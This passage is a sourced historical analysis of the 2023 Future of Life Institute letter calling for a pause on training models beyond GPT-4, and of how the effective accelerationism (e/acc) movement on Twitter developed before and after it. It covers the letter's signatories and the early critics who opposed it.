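# The 2023 AI Pause Letter and the Growth of Effective Accelerationism Online

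## What did the pause letter ask for, and what is effective accelerationism?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released in March 2023. In it the institute asked every AI laboratory to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then the newest model from the company OpenAI. Effective accelerationism, e/acc for short, is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. In the nine months after the letter came out, e/acc went from a Twitter in-group to a subject for profiles in national newspapers and magazines. (Elon Musk, who owned Twitter and also signed the letter, renamed the site X that July.)

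E/acc's founders were already attacking AI safety before the pause letter existed. The timing suggests that the letter's famous call to slow down gave this small group of speed enthusiasts an opponent and an audience, but whether that is right depends heavily on dates.

### The request

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls for an immediate pause that is public and verifiable and includes "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it calls for governments to impose a moratorium.

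The letter's request applied only to the few developers able to train something bigger than GPT-4, so most AI work could continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter's wide release, stressed that the institute did not want a ban on AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on the market.

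Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the first day that the letter did not define "more powerful" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. The Future of Life Institute addressed the definition in its FAQ. It said most researchers accept the computing power used to train a model as a fair measure of how capable it is, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it did not name a figure.

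The letter also proposed that labs and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing hardware, require ways of marking AI-generated content, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. The institute conceded in the FAQ that all this would take longer than six months.

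The letter set six months as a minimum and said that powerful systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be ...", but nobody could say when that would be. A sympathetic reader could take this as a request for a short, specific delay in one kind of training run, while a hostile reader could take it as a call for a halt with no fixed end, enforced by governments.

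### The risks, and the people who worry about them

The letter asked whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, and whether we should automate every job, including the fulfilling ones. Its more far-reaching questions were whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace us, and whether to risk losing control of our civilisation. It said these decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". OpenAI had recently written that at some point developers might need independent review before training new systems, and might need to agree on limits to the growth of computing power, and the letter replied that this point had arrived.

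The later questions come from AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, especially advanced systems that might act against their makers' intentions. AI safety advocacy means publicly arguing and campaigning for caution, research or regulation. Many people in the field worry about existential risk, a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The phrase doesn't appear in the body of the letter, but it is in the titles of some works cited in its notes.

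Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. It is separate from AI safety, but the two overlap because some effective altruists have concluded that reducing the risks from AI is among the best ways to do good. The letter does not mention effective altruism, but e/acc takes its name from EA, and e/acc supporters often treat effective altruists, safety researchers and anyone who wants AI regulated as a single camp.

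The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group founded in 2014. Its co-founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype. Its stated mission in 2023 was to guide powerful new technologies towards "benefiting life" and away from extreme large-scale risks (Hendrix, 2023, *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*). Musk's foundation was a major donor, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and some people suspected Musk of using the letter to slow down competitors. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it. The institute says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with outside AI experts and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and that the other signatories first learned of it when they were asked to sign.

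### Who signed, and when

Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, were among the experts the staff consulted and among the most prominent signatories. Headlines focused on Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Other signatories included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and two people who ran their own AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The signatories did not all agree with every line. Hendrix reported Marcus's view that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right".

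The letter has two dates that people often confuse. The institute's page gives 22 March 2023 as the publication date, and the institute marks anniversaries on that day. The public saw the letter a week later. Kahn's article appeared early on 29 March. Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote on 30 March that the letter had come out "yesterday", and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from Bengio's research institute, Mila, also gives 29 March. In between, journalists held the text under embargo, and someone shared it on social media before the embargo ended. The relevant date for tracing reactions on Twitter is 29 March, so a post from 24 March that jeers at AI safety is almost certainly not a reply to the letter.

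The early leak let pranksters add false signatures to the letter. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates both appeared near the top of the list before the embargo lifted. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, confirmed that both signatures were fake and said the institute had tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared again. The institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its checks caught up.

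This makes the early totals hard to interpret. Hendrix reported more than 1,000 names on 29 March and Kahn more than 1,100; Mathews reported over 1,200 the next day and Reuters over 1,800 on 31 March. Tech Newsday's *Experts calls for a pause in AI development* (2023) put the figure above 3,000 by 3 April. Yet the institute's newsletter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), is dated 31 March and claims more than 30,000 signers. Perhaps the institute was counting submissions it had not yet checked, or perhaps someone updated the web copy later. Either way, the public count in the first week probably depended as much on how quickly signatures were vetted as on how many people signed.

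The later signature counts are more reliable. The Guardian (2023) reported more than 30,000 signatures in September, and the institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly everyone who signed did so within the first six months.

### The labs did not pause

None of the leading labs adopted the pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn's story ran. A spokesperson for Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI researchers, said only that it was helpful for people to be debating different approaches to safety. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he was describing the company's existing schedule and did not make a commitment.

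Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian that he had never expected it to stop companies from working towards models beyond GPT-4. He thought executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". On the first anniversary, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up, though he also pointed to an American executive order, an international summit in Britain and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development, which it said the world still lacks.

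E/acc's supporters spent 2023 arguing against a pause that never took effect, so any influence the letter had on the movement came from its argument and the news coverage it received.

### Accelerationism and e/acc

Accelerationism in its current sense goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land, a leading member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of theorists at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land treated capitalism as a force that remakes society whatever people intend, and thought the way to overcome its limits was to intensify it. In his view, technology and capital would drive each other on until they had transformed culture, politics and perhaps the human species, and sufficiently advanced machines might leave humans behind. The idea stayed obscure for years, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its wider popularity to around 2017.

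Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), shares earlier accelerationism's enthusiasm for speed but drops most of its pessimism. Four people writing under pseudonyms launched it on Twitter and in a newsletter in May 2022. The best known called himself Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former quantum computing engineer at Google who had since founded a chip company, Extropic. According to Fortune (2023), Verdon and his allies believe that driving technological progress, almost regardless of the consequences, is the only ethically justifiable course. They want companies to build and release AI without government restrictions, expect many competing AI systems in a free market to be safer than a few under central control, and usually regard the risk of extinction as negligible. They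 justify these views with a theory about thermodynamics and the origin of life. The name is a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA), combining its "effective" with a word that many effective altruists working on AI would find alarming. Forbes, in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, described e/acc as partly a reaction to EA, and quoted Jezos calling "doomers", people who think AI may destroy humanity, instruments of "evil and civilizational decline".

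### Two claims to test

The first claim is that the pause letter made e/acc grow. The timing fits, but much else happened in the same months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022 and launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter reached the public, and rival companies were rushing out their own products. Almost anyone with a strong opinion about AI could expect a bigger audience that spring. Good evidence for the letter's effect would be growth in e/acc's followers or attention that the general boom does not explain, and preferably statements from people that the letter drew them in. The letter cannot account for any followers or attention e/acc had before 29 March.

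On 3 March 2023 the founders of effective accelerationism held a Twitter Space, a live group audio conversation, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In the transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalls that the group formed when they "started ripping on EAs and AI safety", along with everyone else they saw as trying to control people's lives, and "bonded over that".

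This recollection of e/acc's social origins bears even more directly on the second claim, that supporters defined the movement mainly by their opposition to AI safety advocacy, and it clearly supports that claim. But Jezos immediately went on to name advancing civilisation as the core principle, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), which sets out the philosophy, begins with physics and the emergence of life. A group can form around a shared dislike and still hold a doctrine that doesn't depend on it. Judging the claim therefore requires asking how much of what e/acc's supporters wrote and did would remain without safety advocates to oppose.

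## What was e/acc before the letter appeared?

E/acc was ten months old when the pause letter became public on 29 March 2023. By then its founders had named it, written up its principles and spent months mocking the kind of people who would soon defend a pause. It is harder to tell how many people were listening. Most of the evidence comes from the founders' memories, two amateur transcripts and some screenshots.

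### Late nights on Twitter

In February 2024, after Forbes had revealed his name, Verdon gave one of his fuller accounts of how e/acc began. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), an error-ridden transcript of a Twitter Space, he recalls being lonely while working at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, on something so secret that he hardly socialised even with colleagues. He started holding Spaces at three in the morning to find people who thought as he did. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, the transcript of the founders' conversation with Marc Andreessen, the co-founder bayeslord remembered 5 or 10 people attending, perhaps 20 on a good night.

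The dates people give for this phase differ slightly. Verdon says 2021, The New Atlantis says the early days of the pandemic, and bayeslord, speaking in March 2023, said "a year ago". Probably the loose talk went on for a year or more and the ideas took shape in the spring of 2022. Bayeslord thought the ideas took a month or two to take shape.

AI was only one of the founders' complaints. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, Verdon says that around the turn of 2022 he saw pessimism about the future spreading online, aided by recommendation algorithms, and feared it would be self-fulfilling. He told the musician Grimes in March 2023 that the founders were machine-learning engineers at big technology companies who used pseudonyms so that no PR department could censor their tweets. He also thought those companies made talented engineers ashamed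 of what they built, and he wanted an ideology that treated builders as heroes.

In this account, e/acc began as a way to raise morale, and AI safety was one of several reasons morale was low. Jezos gave AI safety a larger role when he talked to Andreessen. People adjust origin stories to suit the listener, so the posts from 2022 are better evidence than any of these recollections.

### The founding posts

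The earliest known e/acc posts survive in *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopaedia of internet jokes. A user called jayden announced having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged the other three founders, swarthy, Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Swarthy replied on 31 May 2022 with the name "e/acc" and what it stood for.

Jezos posted his own definition early on 1 June. He wrote that effective accelerationism is what you get when machine-learning engineers have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians trying to make themselves the gatekeepers of AI. He ended, "Help unleash the beast, or get out of the way." He was already complaining about people who want to control AI half a year before ChatGPT came out, when nobody had proposed a six-month pause.

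The New Atlantis quotes another announcement by Jezos from the same weeks, which he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or careless post. Several users replied to ask what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja lamented that accelerationism had become a buzzword, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, called its supporters "absolutely bonkers". The magazine doesn't date these replies, so they are weak evidence of how much attention e/acc received in 2022.

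Swarthy also published a newsletter post on 31 May, the first e/acc text of any length, with ten numbered points. Swarthy wrote that humanity's overarching goal is to preserve the light of consciousness, a phrase from a 2018 Elon Musk tweet. In swarthy's view, technology and markets together form "technocapital", a force that grows stronger and that nobody can stop, and whoever first controls AI will have immense power over the future of consciousness. Swarthy argued that people can still affect the outcome, and should try to make a "technocapital singularity" as likely as possible so that new forms of consciousness have the chance to flourish. In this singularity, technology and markets would drive each other into runaway growth.

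In one of the ten points, Swarthy accepted that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life in our corner of the universe, and answered only that trying to stall progress carries risks too. That position is surprisingly mild given e/acc's later reputation. Swarthy also distinguished e/acc from effective altruism and from right-wing accelerationism. But the post included a tweet that bayeslord had written the day before, saying that the train wasn't slowing down and "You cannot melt the GPUs". GPUs are the chips that train AI models, and the line is probably a dig at AI safety writers who had talked about destroying them to buy time.

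On 10 July Beff Jezos and bayeslord followed with their notes on principles, which already included "counter-points against proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking. They credited swarthy in the notes with the original post. In 2024 Verdon instead recalled that the first blog post was on an old newsletter of his own that he could no longer open. The 2022 credit is safer to rely on.

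By early 2023 only two of the four were speaking for the movement. Jezos told Andreessen that "Zesty", presumably swarthy (@zestular on Twitter), had thought of the name. Another speaker said Zesty was "lost to the wind", and bayeslord explained that Zesty was taking time off Twitter. When Verdon talked to Fridman that December, he mentioned only bayeslord as his co-founder.

### How many people noticed?

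Know Your Meme says e/acc gained "moderate virality" in the months after its launch. The entry gives like counts for a few posts and view counts for the more recent ones.

| Date of post | Content | Likes | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2022 | A design for an e/acc flag | 211 | not shown |
| 16 October 2022 | A joke that an Adderall shortage had wounded e/acc | 176 | not shown |
| 17 October 2022 | A jibe that e/acc wants robots to win and murder us | 214 | not shown |
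| 30 January 2023 | A cartoon video mocking calls to use less energy | 1,109 | 417,400 |
| 8 March 2023 | Grimes's suggestion of "aligned acceleration" | 4,206 | 763,300 |
| 10 March 2023 | A joke about an engineer who believes whatever he read last | 1,190 | 178,500 |

The 2022 figures are small, and if anything they overstate support for e/acc that year. Know Your Meme's editors described the June count as the total after ten months and the October counts as totals after six, so they must have checked in about April 2023. The posts may have had fewer likes at the end of 2022. Liking a post also didn't necessarily mean supporting e/acc, since the October jibe came from someone who had met a supporter and thought the ideology contemptible.

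Like counts suggest that interest in e/acc was already rising before the letter appeared. A successful e/acc joke got around 200 likes in October 2022 and over 1,000 at the end of January 2023, two months before the letter. ChatGPT came out in between. These figures come from six posts that an editor picked by hand, so they can't be used to estimate a growth rate, and Grimes's fame could have raised the count on any post she was involved in.

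Follower counts would be better evidence, but none of the speakers gave one that March. Jezos's count would be hard to use anyway. He told listeners in 2024 that he had lost his original account, @BasedBeff, shortly before Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. He said Twitter locked it over posts saying that Covid came from a laboratory, and that he couldn't get back in because he had signed up with a disposable email address. He was posting as @BasedBeffJezos by mid-December. Some of the new account's early growth may have been old followers finding him again, and a chart that starts in the winter of 2022 would make the movement look younger than it was.

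### The conversation with Marc Andreessen

The 3 March 2023 Space with Andreessen is the most informative record of e/acc before the letter. The main speaker besides Andreessen and the two remaining founders was Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit.

The transcript is unofficial and partly a paraphrase. The typist skipped some passages, misspelled names and marked a few speakers only with question marks, so even the quotations here may not be exact. The New Atlantis quotes one of Jezos's remarks in nearly identical words, but its writer may have used the same transcript. The date seems right, because Masad mentions that a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) had gone onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent that day, and the conversation turns to the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA, which happened at the start of March.

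When asked how e/acc began, Jezos started with physics, which he said had led him into nihilism and then out of it. He then described the late-night Twitter Spaces and the "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and other "hall monitors". He said effective altruism was popular, so the founders "decided to troll them a bit" with the name.

Bayeslord's less combative explanation was that many people already held these beliefs but had no word for them until the founders supplied one. Bayeslord also thought that vagueness had helped. The founders were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, so they published only their principles, which left critics with little to attack.

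Jezos described e/acc as a weapon of "memetic warfare", a set of ideas built to spread, against what he and his friends called the "decel psyop", a psychological operation by people who want to slow everything down. He argued that growth makes a society hard to control, so anyone who hopes to decide how wealth is divided needs growth to stop, and talk of doom helps them. He added that clever people he knew had become depressed from reading LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer predicting that AI will kill everyone. He also said he had heard of suicides, but gave no details.

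Andreessen was friendly to e/acc but didn't quite join. "I'm not sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist, you tell me," he said, and called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He thought stagnation had been the main problem since the 1970s. He argued that too little growth turns politics into a fight over how to divide wealth, so society should "slam the throttle forward". He asked if that was e/acc, and Jezos told him he had it exactly right.

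This first statement of sympathy barely touched on AI. Andreessen was harsher when he turned to AI safety later in the conversation. He said that a class of intellectuals in San Francisco or Oxford working out the best path for civilisation, and then using the state to impose it, reminded him of communism. He warned about people who produce "large and cohesive" philosophies, citing Lenin, who was an obscure writer for 25 years until a government found a use for him. He thought European regulators might well adopt such ideas about AI. Andreessen therefore already held this view when the Future of Life Institute called for a government moratorium less than four weeks later.

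Bayeslord's fear of central control had a more specific source, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bayeslord summarised it, "super paraphrasing", as a recommendation for a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government, and said, "I just don't want to live in a panopticon." That summary is unfair to Bostrom, who argues that if some future invention would let small groups devastate civilisation, reliably preventing this would take far more surveillance and global governance than we have now. But bayeslord worried about who might act on the idea. When bayeslord and Jezos were discussing the paper in January 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried was gaining political influence, and such a government no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

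The founders also objected to policies similar to some that the Future of Life Institute's letter would soon propose, such as government tracking of large stocks of computing hardware. When Masad asked about plans to regulate GPUs, Bayeslord said people had suggested that, along with licences for training models, and called the fragile supply of chips the weakest point for anyone who wanted acceleration. Jezos imagined the chipmaker Nvidia selling only to organisations that a "priesthood" had approved.

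Masad was the least impressed with how far e/acc had spread. He said stories about machines escaping control are thousands of years old and spread easily. He called e/acc interesting but "still kind of a nerdy thing", with no equally catchy answer to the idea that AI would kill everyone.

### Grimes and the founders

Grimes, who has children with Musk, joined the argument a few days later. In a post on 8 March, she suggested "aligned acceleration" as an alternative and asked how she could persuade e/acc's supporters to increase alignment research a thousandfold. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

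On 11 March the founders took part in a podcast debate, Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). It ran for more than two hours, and Moment of Zen's contents list includes "Why AI safety is the wrong frame" and a segment making the case for AI safety. Grimes then met the founders in a Space dated 12 March. The transcript, diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), has the same faults as the Andreessen one. In it, Bayeslord refers to the podcast "we just did", which supports the date.

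Grimes gave her warning 17 days before the pause letter became public, so the exchange was not part of the row over the letter. Readers of The New Atlantis could easily think it was, because the magazine quotes the warning after describing the letter and dates it only to "last March".

"You are freaking people out," she told them. She said that posts about the futility of trying to stop the train were causing panic at nonprofits, which would lead to the top-down regulation that e/acc wanted to avoid. She said she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for such rules, and that the lobbyist was considering it because of the founders' own posts. Nobody else in the Space could check that. Jezos asked whether accelerationism had come up among regulators at all, and bayeslord had seen no sign of it.

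She also called the constant mockery of Yudkowsky "kind of mean" and said it could make the movement unwelcoming. She thought it could backfire too, since anyone who looked up the ideas e/acc was attacking would find far more writing arguing for doom than against it. People at parties, she said, now apologised before saying that researchers ought to understand how their models work. She thought the founders still wrote as if only a small circle that got the jokes would read them, although strangers had started reading.

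Jezos wouldn't back down, saying, "I don't think we will want to chill, to be honest." He said, "We're just some anons on twitter," while Yudkowsky had been well known for years and executives at the largest AI companies listened to people who shared his fears. He argued that those companies would use the fear to win rules that shut out competitors.

Jezos and Masad also talked as though the doomers were already winning. Jezos said their message had become "really really popular" in recent weeks. Masad recalled how badly Yudkowsky's appearance on the podcast Bankless had frightened people, and predicted that the New York Times would be writing about him within a year or so. The founders felt in early March that they were facing a surge of publicity for AI doom, and they had already decided to answer it with ridicule. This complicates any account in which the letter first prompted e/acc to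 respond to the doomers.

Bayeslord was more conciliatory and said repeatedly that there was nothing wrong with alignment work. Bayeslord praised the lab Anthropic for its research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and objected only when people used safety as a route to power and regulation. Jezos even claimed to favour alignment more than many doomers did, saying he wanted AI that worked. Grimes replied that nobody could tell this from their tweets.

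### The position in late March

E/acc's name and its enemies both date from 2022, so they can't have come from the letter. The founders were using the terms "doomer" and "decel" by early March at the latest, and the first screenshots show Jezos and bayeslord with "e/acc" already in their display names. Andreessen's sympathy, Grimes's attention and the plan to fight with memes also came before the letter.

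E/acc had little reach. Masad thought it was for nerds, and even Jezos, who had every reason to boast, called himself and his friends nobodies. Bayeslord spoke of "rapid product-market fit", but he was a founder giving his impression of a friendly part of Twitter. The national newspapers and magazines had not yet run their profiles. When Know Your Meme's editors compiled their entry, apparently in about April 2023, all eight references they listed were tweets, newsletter posts or archived copies of them.

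## Who opposed the letter in its first weeks, and on what grounds?

The pause letter's critics in its first weeks were mostly linguists, computer scientists, executives and free-market writers with no known connection to e/acc. They often disagreed with one another as sharply as with the letter. Some thought the Future of Life Institute had greatly exaggerated AI's power, while others thought AI was so useful that delaying it would do harm. E/acc's founders had been making a version of the second argument for ten months, but their dated responses to the letter are much harder to find.

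### Critics who thought the letter oversold AI

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, started a Twitter thread about the letter on 28 March, when the text was circulating ahead of its official release. Her main tweet received more than 1,400 likes within two days, according to Know Your Meme's *Open Letter to Pause AI*. Bender called the letter "dripping with #Aihype". She thought describing current systems as "human-competitive" helped companies sell them. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported that she wanted policymakers to look instead at how people use the technology to gain power. She also distrusted the Future of Life Institute because of its ties to longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to the very distant future.

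Three days later Bender published a reply with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). All four had worked on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that the letter cites in support. They accepted some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had suggested in the 2021 paper. But they accused the institute of stirring up fear of imaginary "powerful digital minds" while companies took people's data, exploited workers and gathered power. They wanted the law to make those companies document their training data and answer for what their products do.

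They also denied that the race to build bigger models was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". The same objection could be made to e/acc's founding post, which described "technocapital" as unstoppable. Gebru openly scorned the movement, and these four critics were not part of an accelerationist backlash against the letter.

Other researchers cited in the letter also objected. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who said AI could worsen threats like climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

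Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, responded to the letter on their blog, AI Snake Oil. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they answered each speculative harm it raised with a present one. On propaganda, they replied that getting people to see disinformation had always been harder than writing it. They worried more about people trusting a chatbot's confident mistakes, and gave the example of CNET, a news site that found errors in 41 of the 77 financial articles it had drafted with an automated tool. On jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to people earning less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT. They thought fears about losing control of civilisation had drawn attention away from hackers, who could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential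 information.

They also doubted that a pause could contain the technology. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, and many people know how to build them. A four-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They added that the main gains in usefulness now came from connecting models to other software, which a pause in training would not affect. They preferred to use product safety and consumer protection rules to regulate the products that companies build with AI.

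The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, answered many of its critics that week in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He agreed that the institute had muddled propaganda and job losses together with human extinction, and thought these problems needed very different remedies. He was sure the institute had done this on purpose, as a peace offering to people worried about present harms, and observed that few of them had accepted it. But he saw the model on the laptop as a reason to focus on training, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, and training one more powerful than GPT-4 took money, time and specialised equipment. By his count, at most four organisations could do it within six months.

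This is a good answer if the danger comes from future models. But Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a pause on new training would do nothing for the artists or the people filtering text. The letter also asked for audits and for liability when AI causes harm, so Gebru and colleagues went too far in writing that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. People could also care about present harms and still support a slowdown. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* argued for one, drawing on that month's news, including fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, cuts to AI ethics teams and the leak of Meta's model.

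### Critics who feared government control

Andrew Ng had helped launch Google Brain and was running the startup Landing AI. Fortune quoted him on 29 March calling the moratorium "a terrible idea". He thought AI was already doing a great deal of good, and cited new uses in education, health care and food. He also saw no realistic way to carry out a pause unless governments enforced it, and he thought letting governments halt technologies they don't understand would set a terrible precedent and damage competition.

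On 7 April Ng discussed the letter online with Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, under the title *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). According to PC Gamer, LeCun's signature on the letter had been forged, as had Xi Jinping's. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate products, as they do drugs and aircraft, but to leave research alone. He compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press, which he blamed for turning the region into an intellectual backwater.

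Ng thought human-level AI might be 30 or 50 years away, and couldn't see how a six-month pause so early would help. He also rejected the comparison that the letter's supporters liked to draw with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for some kinds of DNA research. A virus could escape from a laboratory and be impossible to recall, but Ng saw no realistic risk of an AI escaping, and pointed out that governments could order companies to switch off their servers.

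Neither Ng nor LeCun opposed safety work. Ng suggested more of it, along with auditing, transparency and public funding for basic research. LeCun was already using the term "AI doomers", which Ng called interesting, but neither claimed the e/acc label.

When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun said that companies should withdraw a product if a small trial showed real harm, and that cars and aeroplanes had become safe this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME*, published the day the letter was released, gives the standard reply that people can't learn from a mistake that kills all of them. Much of the disagreement therefore depended on whether AI might become that dangerous, and how soon. Zvi accepted this, and wrote that anyone who believed human-level AI was almost certainly far off probably shouldn't support the letter.

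Free-market writers had a more general objection. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Bailey (2023) argued that people advance by trial and error and that AI would be no exception. In Faster, Please's *No to the AI Pause*, James Pethokoukis asked how the previous three years might have gone if someone had paused mRNA vaccine research in the late 2010s. Zvi called the economist Tyler Cowen the "de facto opposition leader" because Cowen was reposting almost every argument against the letter he could find. In Zvi's rather unfriendly summary, Cowen thought that regulation never works as intended and that temporary government programmes often become permanent.

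These three writers come closest to e/acc. Andreessen and bayeslord had made similar complaints about state control on 3 March. But distrust of regulators is much older than e/acc and doesn't depend on its theories about physics, and none of the three seems to have used the e/acc label.

Zvi replied to Cowen and Ng that nobody had proposed a government programme, since the first step was for a few labs to agree among themselves.

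But the letter called for a government moratorium if the labs didn't arrange a pause themselves, and they showed no sign of doing so. Ng was therefore objecting to something the institute had actually proposed.

Zvi conceded more about the letter's standard for resuming development. He thought that requiring developers to be confident that a system's effects would be positive was close to a ban. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked when the signatories thought it would ever be safe to resume, and why they had chosen six months rather than six weeks or six years. Zvi replied that six weeks was too short to achieve anything and that nobody would agree to six years. He would allow development to resume if the risk of extinction was acceptably small. This condition is clearer than the letter's, but someone must still judge what counts as acceptable.

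### Executives who thought it could not work

Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, complained that there were "no literal proposals in the actual moratorium", according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Tim Hwang, who ran the regulatory-data company FiscalNote, thought the letter raised valid concerns but told Meyer it was impractical to ask a whole industry to stop making money. His company had just begun letting ChatGPT draw on its data, so he had an interest in the outcome. Others said China would carry on anyway. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, responded to talk of pulling the plug by saying she wasn't sure there was a single plug.

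By 11 April, Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had also opposed the letter, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

Zvi found it odd to reject a call for cooperation because nobody would ever cooperate. He compared the demand for more detail to refusing a ceasefire until both sides had settled a trade agreement. He didn't expect a pause either, and valued the letter mainly as practice for later, harder agreements. A commenter who had seen the work on the letter from the inside told Zvi that one aim was to show people who feared whatever came after GPT-4 how many others felt the same. If so, the letter could achieve that aim without stopping any training runs. The commenter expected 100,000 signatures, about three times as many as the institute's page eventually showed.

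### Calls to speed up

A few critics went further and asked for AI research to go faster. The best organised were at LAION, a non-profit network that promotes open-source AI. Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) dated their *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH* 29 March, the day the letter was officially released. They called slowing down "understandable but untenable", arguing that companies and states would continue their work in secret while public researchers lost the ability to check it.

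LAION's alternative was an international supercomputing centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with at least 100,000 specialised chips for training AI models. Governments would pay for it, and researchers would use it to build models on the scale of GPT-4 and release them openly. The centre would include safety laboratories with graded security levels like those in biology. In *Open-source AI*, Hahn presented LAION's petition as a counterpoint to the pause letter.

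The petition doesn't use the e/acc label, and its politics fit the movement poorly. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted democratically elected institutions to oversee the centre and democratic governments to regulate its riskier work. Jezos and bayeslord shared their fear that a few large companies would control AI, but wanted to keep the state out of it. The petition also drew far fewer signatures than the letter. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) gives a final count of 3,627.

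The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Meyer describes as reliably friendly to big technology companies, also argued that the United States should accelerate. That is an ordinary lobbying position, and the think tank would probably have taken it even if e/acc had never existed.

Anonymous forum users sounded more like e/acc. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 27, 2023*, a thread on the forum The Motte, the user who introduced the letter wanted "as many competitive superhuman AIs as possible" and feared that a slowdown would give the state time to take control of the technology. Another user preferred a tiny chance of human extinction to sleepwalking into despotism. Both posts resemble Jezos's views, but the first user said this attitude came from desperation, and that a long, gradual "AI summer" like the one in the letter would be fine in principle if it were believable.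 Neither user adopted the e/acc label in those posts. People could evidently reach e/acc's conclusions without belonging to it, so it is risky to count every enthusiastic opponent of the pause as an e/acc supporter.

### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

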